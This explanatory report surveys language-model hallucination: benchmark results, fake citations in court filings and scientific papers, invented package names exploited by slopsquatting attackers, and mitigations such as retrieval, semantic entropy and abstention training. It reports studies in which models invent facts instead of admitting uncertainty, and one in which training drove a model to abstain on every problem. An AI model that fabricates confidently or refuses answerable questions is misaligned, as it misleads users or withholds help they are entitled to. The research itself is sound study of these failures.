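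For legal cases, a claim fails if it cites a real judgment with the wrong year or if its source supports only part of the claim. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so GPT-5-mini instead checks the whole answer and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Legal | Medical | Research | Programming | Average |
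|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average fabrication rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but its rate for programming rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's for legal cases.

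The averages are hard to interpret because they combine two units. The first three columns are shares of claims, while the programming column is a share of whole answers, which have many more chances to fail. If each of 20 function calls in a program had a 2% chance of being invented, about a third of such programs would contain at least one invented call. The 30.2% also covers only cited claims on deliberately difficult subjects, so it doesn't measure how often Claude makes false statements in ordinary conversation.

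### Invented sources and misdescribed ones

A reader can often catch an invented reference by looking it up, but it takes much longer to discover that a real paper does not support the claim attached to it. Fan and colleagues report how often the reference itself failed on the research questions. Subtracting this from the total failure rate gives the share of claims whose reference is real but does not support them.

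| Model | Reference fails | Real reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but GPT-5.2 still gave real references with unsupported claims about as often as before. Among its claims that cited a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% without search to 49% with it. For Claude, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

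Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference arose partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, which it could read in full. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that were easier to access, and a researcher who needs the original papers might not see the same benefit.

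### Follow-up questions, reasoning and obscure subjects

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose during a conversation. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers came up again later. Most did not, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. The rates may also have risen because follow-up questions required details that are harder to get right. In programming the rate fell, because conversations tended to move from building something to fixing one function.

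Reasoning before answering lowered GPT-5.2's fabrication rate on legal questions from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. More effort led it to cite 1,073 different sources instead of 734, and each additional citation can be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

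Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers. Some were real but little known, including papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were made up by the researchers, such as "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". Models abstained more often on the made-up items and gave false answers more often about the real ones. This fits the circuits described in the previous section, in which recognizing a name can suppress a refusal. A little-known painter's name may be just familiar enough to do this. Trick questions about nonexistent things, a popular way to test chatbots, can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

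All the models in these experiments came out between August and December 2025, and the figures will probably go out of date quickly. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8%, while GPT-5, released four months earlier, averaged 71.8%.

### Can language models check facts?

Nearly all of these figures rely on model judges, language models that grade other models' output. Their accuracy depends on the task, and comparing a short answer with a known correct one is fairly easy. Artificial Analysis chose its original grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its answer checks to a newer model, and most scores on its overall index changed by less than a point.

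In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about a subject he knew perfectly, his own life, and then had other models judge the answers for errors. The best judges reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means that a judge found every error and raised no false alarms. This is a good result, but it covers only one person's biography.

Deciding whether a research paper supports a claim is harder. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking roughly 120 claims from ten answers. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with their joint verdict.

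| Comparison | Is the reference real? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older method | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can miss evidence deep in a document. HalluHard's judge reads more and does better, but it still disagreed with the students on about one claim in eight. The sample of 120 claims gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points and is too small to show whether GPT-5-mini favors other OpenAI models.

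Judges' mistakes matter most when the true hallucination rate is low. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of correct claims and 5% of hallucinated ones. If a model hallucinates in 60% of its claims, the judge will report 59%, which is close enough. If the true rate is 2%, the judge will report almost 7%, and most of the claims it flags will have been flagged by mistake. A difference between 2% and 4%, like the one in OpenAI's announcement, could come from the grading as easily as from the model.

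### Summaries of a supplied document

In another common test, the model summarizes a document, and anything in the summary that the document does not support counts as a hallucination. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, publishes the best-known ranking based on this kind of test. It has done so since 2023, using its own detection model, HHEM, to check the summaries, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They report that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when given the relevant material.

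FaithJudge is a model judge proposed as an improvement on automatic detectors like HHEM, which have limitations. It learns from examples of hallucinations marked by people. Some of these examples come from FaithBench, a collection of summaries by recent models in which people have marked the hallucinations.

Vectara later replaced the original documents with a harder set because the top models' scores were so close that the ranking could barely distinguish them. Rates from before and after the change are not comparable. Vectara sells products in this field, and it also runs the test, built the detector and chose the documents, so independent confirmation of the results would be useful.

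### Why the rankings change

Google's FACTS benchmark tests the same models in several of these ways. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | From a supplied document | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

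When models answer from memory, Gemini leads Claude by 46 points. The gap shrinks to 11 points with search and 7 with a supplied document, where GPT-5 narrowly takes first place. Models that store more facts have an advantage on memory tests. The search and document tests depend more on finding a passage, reading it properly and not adding to it, which a model can do well without knowing much about the subject.

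Some of the answers that Gemini did not get right in its overall score of 68.8% may have been admissions of ignorance. If so, Hacks/Hackers, an organization for journalists and technologists, is too pessimistic in interpreting the score to mean that the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. Scores published by Kalai and colleagues imply that Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 37% of questions on the original SimpleQA correctly and 30% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 33%. Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, and HalluHard ignores abstentions. This is one reason why Claude can score far below its rivals on one test and level with them on another.

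The tests discussed so far also differ in subject matter, difficulty and grading, so it is hard to tell which of these changes the ranking. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies its own definition of hallucination to small worlds in which a computer can determine what is true. One is a grid of rooms with objects, fires and floods, another uses chess positions, and the third uses records of programming work on a Linux computer. Researchers can hide part of a world or add a misleading sign while leaving everything else the same. Scoring follows fixed rules and needs no model judge.

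In the grid world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible and 25.3% of questions about what would happen next, such as which tiles a flood would reach. Fan and colleagues would not call most of these prediction errors hallucinations, because they treat faulty reasoning as a separate problem. HalluWorld counts any false claim about its world as a hallucination, so its overall rates are not comparable with HalluHard's either.

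Extra reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about visible things from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about consequences from 20.1% to 25.2%. Written information could also mislead the model. In one level, the model got 42.0% of questions wrong when a notice board correctly explained the rules, and 28.4% wrong without the board.

Some questions could not be answered from the available evidence, and the correct response was to say so. GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions was 0.1% in the grid world, but on the Linux records, which are long and messy, it gave a definite answer to 23.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 39.4% of the time, and Kimi K2.6 73.1%. Kimi's error rate in the grid world was 1.9%, so a model that abstains well on a tidy test may still invent answers when it has to search through 50,000 characters of computer output.

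## What harm has fabricated text done in courts and research?

The first widely known court case about invented precedents is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers opposing the airline Avianca's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim used ChatGPT for research because their legal database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. They also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

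The judge attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported the fake case's full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

### Counting court cases

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. The 2025 figures below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the May 2026 figure from the database itself, and the latest from Vaquill, a legal data company.

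| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

Charlotin counts a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. He also counts some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total depends on such choices. In early June 2026 he had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning about unverifiable citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

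Nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI, so these numbers cannot give an error rate. The growth could come from more use of AI, or from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more often. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, and asks why so few cases from 2023 and 2024 have since come to light. But the database includes a case only if a court wrote about the problem. A fake citation that everyone missed in 2023 led to no such decision, so the shortage of old cases is weak evidence either way.

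It is often unclear whether AI was involved. Vaquill found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 117 name a tool and another 321 list it as "Implied". The English barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that an entry in his collection does not establish that anyone used AI.

### Who files the faulty papers?

People without a lawyer account for most of the recorded court cases involving fabricated text, with 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count (59%) and 64 of the 100 British entries in Lee's. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

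Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* identifies the firms behind 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn points out that small firms dominate the American legal profession, so these figures do not show that they are more careless. Small firms may also do more of the work in which these errors come to light.

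The penalties are usually modest. Among the 158 entries for American lawyers that list a dollar figure, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These figures mix fines with the other side's legal costs. Several courts have punished lawyers more for covering up the mistake than for making it. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

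### A prosecutor's nonexistent precedent

In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a case in which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, had relied on a nonexistent precedent. A 14-year-old boy was challenging the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting him for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) and Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) quote the judgment at length.

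A senior Crown prosecutor made the decision on April 21, 2026. She cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times in her written reasons. The CPS disclosed the reasons on October 7, less than two weeks before the hearing, and the boy's lawyers found that no such case existed. On October 15 the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision of the House of Lords. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had listed were not in that case either, and were wrong in law.

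The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. They considered whether the principles were wrong, regardless of the case she had attributed them to. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial and criticised the others, but the judges rejected those criticisms. They dismissed the challenge, and the prosecution continued.

The cited case does not exist, but it is not certain that AI was used. The judgment does not mention AI, and the CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. The Guardian reported that it understood the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search.

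A fake citation creates work even when it does not decide a case. Here it led to a witness statement and an extra ground of challenge days before the hearing. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that such errors waste the court's and the other side's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges falsely named as authors. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

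Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. The search could not cover the many lower courts that never publish their decisions.

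### Legal research tools

Specialist tools for lawyers search a library of real cases and give the results to a language model, which should make invented precedents rarer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested three of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library. The study also tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, so its results describe an older generation of products.

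Those percentages refer to answers to test questions. A careful lawyer would correct many such errors before filing, but some still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the appeals court noted that risks remain even with tools from trusted legal companies.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Science is easier to audit than law because most papers list their sources and large catalogs record published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two catalogs, used a language model to clean up the references they couldn't match, and searched Google Scholar for those still unmatched.

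A missing title does not prove fabrication, since the catalogs have gaps and software misreads some references. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many titles were missing before chatbots became common, and counted only the later increase. For example, if 1.0% of titles were missing in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented. These are their estimates for August 2025:

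| Collection | Contents | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method cannot identify individual fake references or show that a language model wrote them. But a link to AI is plausible, because rates of invented references were higher in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing.

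Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. This suggests that authors accept some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them, and that wholly fake papers are a small part of the problem. Review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The team also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

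A study in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues (2026) also found a steep rise, but at a much lower level. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share rose by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, or an extra 1 paper in 50. Some of this gap may exist because Zhao and colleagues estimated an overall increase, while Topaz and colleagues identified particular fakes. The number of affected papers remains very uncertain.

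Checking references by hand gives firmer results for small fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, a major conference in the field, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One fake combined the title and venue of a real paper with the names of well-known researchers who had not written it. Zhao and colleagues' search would have missed it because it checked only titles.

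Specialists in language models also publish papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

An invented reference leaves a claim without the evidence it appears to have, although none of these counts measures how often a paper's conclusion depended on one. Invented references can also misdirect credit. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in them had 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

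Fake references may become harder to detect as more papers repeat them. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so they would have missed any fake cited that often.

### Invented software packages

Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries. If a language model invents a package name, the download normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can learn which names models tend to invent and upload malicious code under them.

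In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026 and later checked the package names against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier used the same prompts and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Most of the improvement is therefore in open models, represented in Churilov's study by DeepSeek V3.2. The five models could not look anything up, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so a coding agent that checks the registry might do much better.

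Attackers have exploited few of these names so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for malware. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov did not measure installations, so the number of programmers harmed is unknown.

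Package counts need careful checking too. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct code as wrong, such as Python programs that load the package scikit-image under the name "skimage". *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 179 of 823 package names from models running on users' own computers. Only half of the flagged names were missing from the Python registry, so the rate of nonexistent packages would be about 11% instead of 22%.

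### Do readers notice?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help people spot false answers. Their 560 American participants each read nine answers from language models, three true, three slightly false and three very false. On swallowing gum, the slightly false answer claimed that it often blocks the intestines, and the very false one that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results, and a third ran its own search. Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5, with these averages:

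| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Very false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results helped participants distinguish true answers from slightly false ones. The gap between their ratings of the two grew from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when participants did their own searches. Even with search results, they rated slightly false answers above the middle of the scale, although about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer.

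The conditions favored catching errors, since the experimenters asked about accuracy every time and the questions covered everyday subjects. A busy lawyer or peer reviewer may not think to check, and may need to read a whole judgment or paper to find the error. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave checking to the user, because participants who saw search results rated the language model lower, at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 among those who did not.

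## What reduces fabrication in text, and by how much?

Methods for reducing fabrication either supply facts that the model lacks or stop it from answering when it is likely to be wrong. Supplying facts can produce more correct answers, but the model may repeat mistakes from its sources. Stopping doubtful answers usually blocks some correct ones too.

### Retrieval and web search

A retrieval system looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. For a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals, the software typically splits the documents into passages, stores an embedding of each, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. To search the web, the software sends queries to a search engine. If the search succeeds, the model can copy a fact, such as a person's birthday, that was not in its training data.

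Retrieval often helps, but by very different amounts. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's fabrication rate on HalluHard, while the specialist legal research tools still hallucinated often. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The documents cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61% of questions to 47%. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers went from 53% to 54%, although its correct answers rose from 32% to 38%. It abstained less often with documents, and some of the extra answers were wrong.

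The web also contains outdated and contradictory pages. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which a Google search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. The table shows the percentage that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
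| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

The three OpenAI models used ChatGPT's own search. The researchers instead pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, and the model's accuracy halved. Most of the loss was on questions it could previously answer from memory. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. Pasting in results didn't help GPT-4.1 either (14.6%), so it seems to matter whether a model has learned to search for itself.

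A model can still answer wrongly when it has the right pages. GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0% of the questions correctly when given only pages containing the evidence. Increasing the number of misleading pages from 12 to 30 cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 24.0% to 3.9%, even though the page with the answer came first.

These questions are hard for people too. Five researchers with up to 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, compared with 28.0% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 scored much higher on the full set, but Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and could not rule out that it had been exposed to them. Like other accuracy scores, these do not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

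### Asking the same question ten times

A model's output is partly random, so asking it the same question repeatedly can reveal whether it has a definite answer. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check used two answers. Semantic entropy uses more answers and measures how widely their meanings vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it as a hallucination detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024).

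Suppose a user asks where a minor painter was born, and the software runs the question through the model ten times. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon, France" would normally go in the same group. For each group, the software multiplies the group's share of the answers by minus the natural logarithm of that share, then adds up the results.

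| Meaning | Answers | Share | Share × −log(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Lyon | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Born in Marseille | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Born in Grenoble | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers meant Lyon, and 2.30 if they named ten different cities. The software must group answers by meaning, because ten differently worded answers that all meant Lyon would score 2.30 if it compared only the wording. A developer chooses the threshold above which the software withholds an answer. At 0.5, it would withhold this one, even though Lyon might be correct.

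Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, used semantic entropy to choose which answers to withhold, testing it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 59% when they withheld the same number using the model's token probabilities. The improvement is large, but it requires generating several answers to every question and comparing them.

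The method may not work on very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was on average higher for correct responses than for hallucinated ones, the opposite of what detection requires. The best detector, which asked the model to assess its own answer, rated a hallucinated response as more likely to be hallucinated than a correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hallucination rates varied 37-fold between subject areas, so the pooled results may partly reflect the subject of the question.

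Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently, whatever the model's size. If the model names the same wrong city ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe.

### Training models to abstain

Another approach is to train the model to say "I don't know". R-Tuning, an older method, teaches this with examples. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answers each training question 256 times. If it is never right, they make "I don't know" the correct answer to that question, then fine-tune the model on the resulting examples. This can make the model too cautious. R-Tuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53% to 34%, but also cut its correct answers from 32% to 20%.

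Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning instead. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the abstentions become more likely. If the reward measured only accuracy, both would score −1 and the model would learn nothing from that group.

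The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the four sets of questions, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Documents supplied | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | No | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy reward | No | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | No | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| No extra training | Yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Accuracy reward | Yes | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
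| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The accuracy reward eliminated abstention, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. This is more direct evidence than their survey of benchmarks because it compares the same model trained with different rewards. Without documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and reduced correct answers by only about one per hundred questions. With documents, the model gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than before training.

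Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain far too often. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a small model 1 point for solving a mathematics problem, 0.4 for abstaining and nothing for an error. Under a standard training method, the model learned to abstain on every training problem. This happened because the training signal shrinks as one outcome becomes nearly certain. A model that abstains 99% of the time rarely produces a correct solution, so training does little to push it back toward trying.

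Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes this quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

The number *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a model that always abstains is severely penalized. This keeps the model trying to solve problems. Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing," so a user can change the level without retraining.

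When instructed always to attempt an answer, a 4-billion-parameter model got 79.1% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, wrong. The most cautious instruction cut that to 8.9%. The model's success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, from at most 20.9% to at most 17.8%, so the cautious version abstained on at least 73% of problems. At least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. Mistakes in mathematics differ from invented facts, so the result does not show how much the method would reduce fabricated references.

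A model can instead attach a confidence level to each answer and let the user or other software decide whether to rely on the answer. This works poorly without special training. When Kim and colleagues asked several models for a confidence score with each answer, the models gave high scores to wrong answers too. The scores were near zero only when the answer was already some form of "I don't know."

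A training method called RLCR rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. In Arora and colleagues' tests, using RLCR and withholding low-confidence answers produced fewer correct answers and more errors than using GracefulRL did.

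### Does reasoning make models less willing to abstain?

Leading models now reason at length before they answer, and developers train them to do so by rewarding correct solutions. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects abstention. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating her weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. A response counts as an abstention if it admits uncertainty or points out what is missing.

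The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the questions they should have declined to answer. They did worse even on mathematics problems after the researchers removed necessary information, often making up the missing numbers and solving the problem. When one of the reasoning models, s1.1, had more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and less often on one dataset. Making models larger didn't help either. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

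The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards, which favor definite answers, are responsible. An instruction describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, with little unnecessary abstention. The model that judged the responses matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

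Later work supports their explanation. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects the model was not trained on, such as history and medicine. On a scale where 1 means abstaining on exactly the right questions, it scored 0.677 with the most cautious instruction, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 0.590. The cautious model also wrote statements of doubt in its reasoning and then abstained. In one case, it wrote that it was "not entirely confident in solving this problem manually" before answering "I don't know".

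Reasoning training therefore does not have to make models worse at abstaining, and more reasoning can reduce fabrication, as it did for GPT-5.2 on HalluHard's legal questions. Kirichenko and colleagues studied models from 2024 and early 2025, and Arora and colleagues studied small models, so neither study shows how well the leading models of late 2026 abstain.

### Reading the model's internal activity

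A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. To build one, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers and record the numbers that some of its layers produce. They train the classifier to predict from those numbers whether each answer was correct. When the model answers a new question, the probe uses the same kind of numbers to compute a confidence score. This takes much less computing than sampling ten answers, but it requires labeled examples and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

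Zhang and colleagues compared probes with semantic entropy and abstention training. They adjusted the thresholds so that every method answered as many questions as TruthRL did, because a method could otherwise gain simply by answering fewer. The table shows the average results across three models and three sets of questions.

| Method | Wrong share of the answers given |
|---|---|
| Original model with semantic entropy | 31.3% |
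| Original model with a probe | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Accuracy-trained model with semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy-trained model with a probe | 26.0% |

The probe did about as well as semantic entropy on the original models and used less compute per answer. TruthRL did better than both, mainly because training had improved its answers; it was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a probe therefore worked about as well as TruthRL. Compared with three versions of TruthRL, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 points lower and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, but nearly all of the advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B.

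Accuracy training sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes remained more reliable because the researchers fitted a new one after training. A developer who updates a model would also have to fit a new probe.

### Errors that rephrasing can correct

All these detectors look for signs of uncertainty in what the model writes, in how its answers vary or in its internal activity. Kim and colleagues asked which errors produce such signs. Their audit of 91 papers found that researchers often turn to external knowledge too early. About 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed new information, and most of those had not tested whether rephrasing the question would fix the error. Yet 19 of the 24 authors they surveyed thought it mattered whether a model lacks a fact or merely misapplies it.

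To tell these apart, Kim and colleagues took factual questions from two existing benchmarks, wrote 30 paraphrases of each with AI help, and checked that none gave hints. They combined the paraphrases with several instructions and randomness settings. If the model got the original question wrong but any variation produced the correct answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah. If the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt, they called the error a "confabulation". Other researchers use that word for answers that change from one attempt to the next, so "recoverable" and "persistent" are clearer names for the two kinds of error. A third group contained questions that the model never got right but answered with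 doubt at least once.

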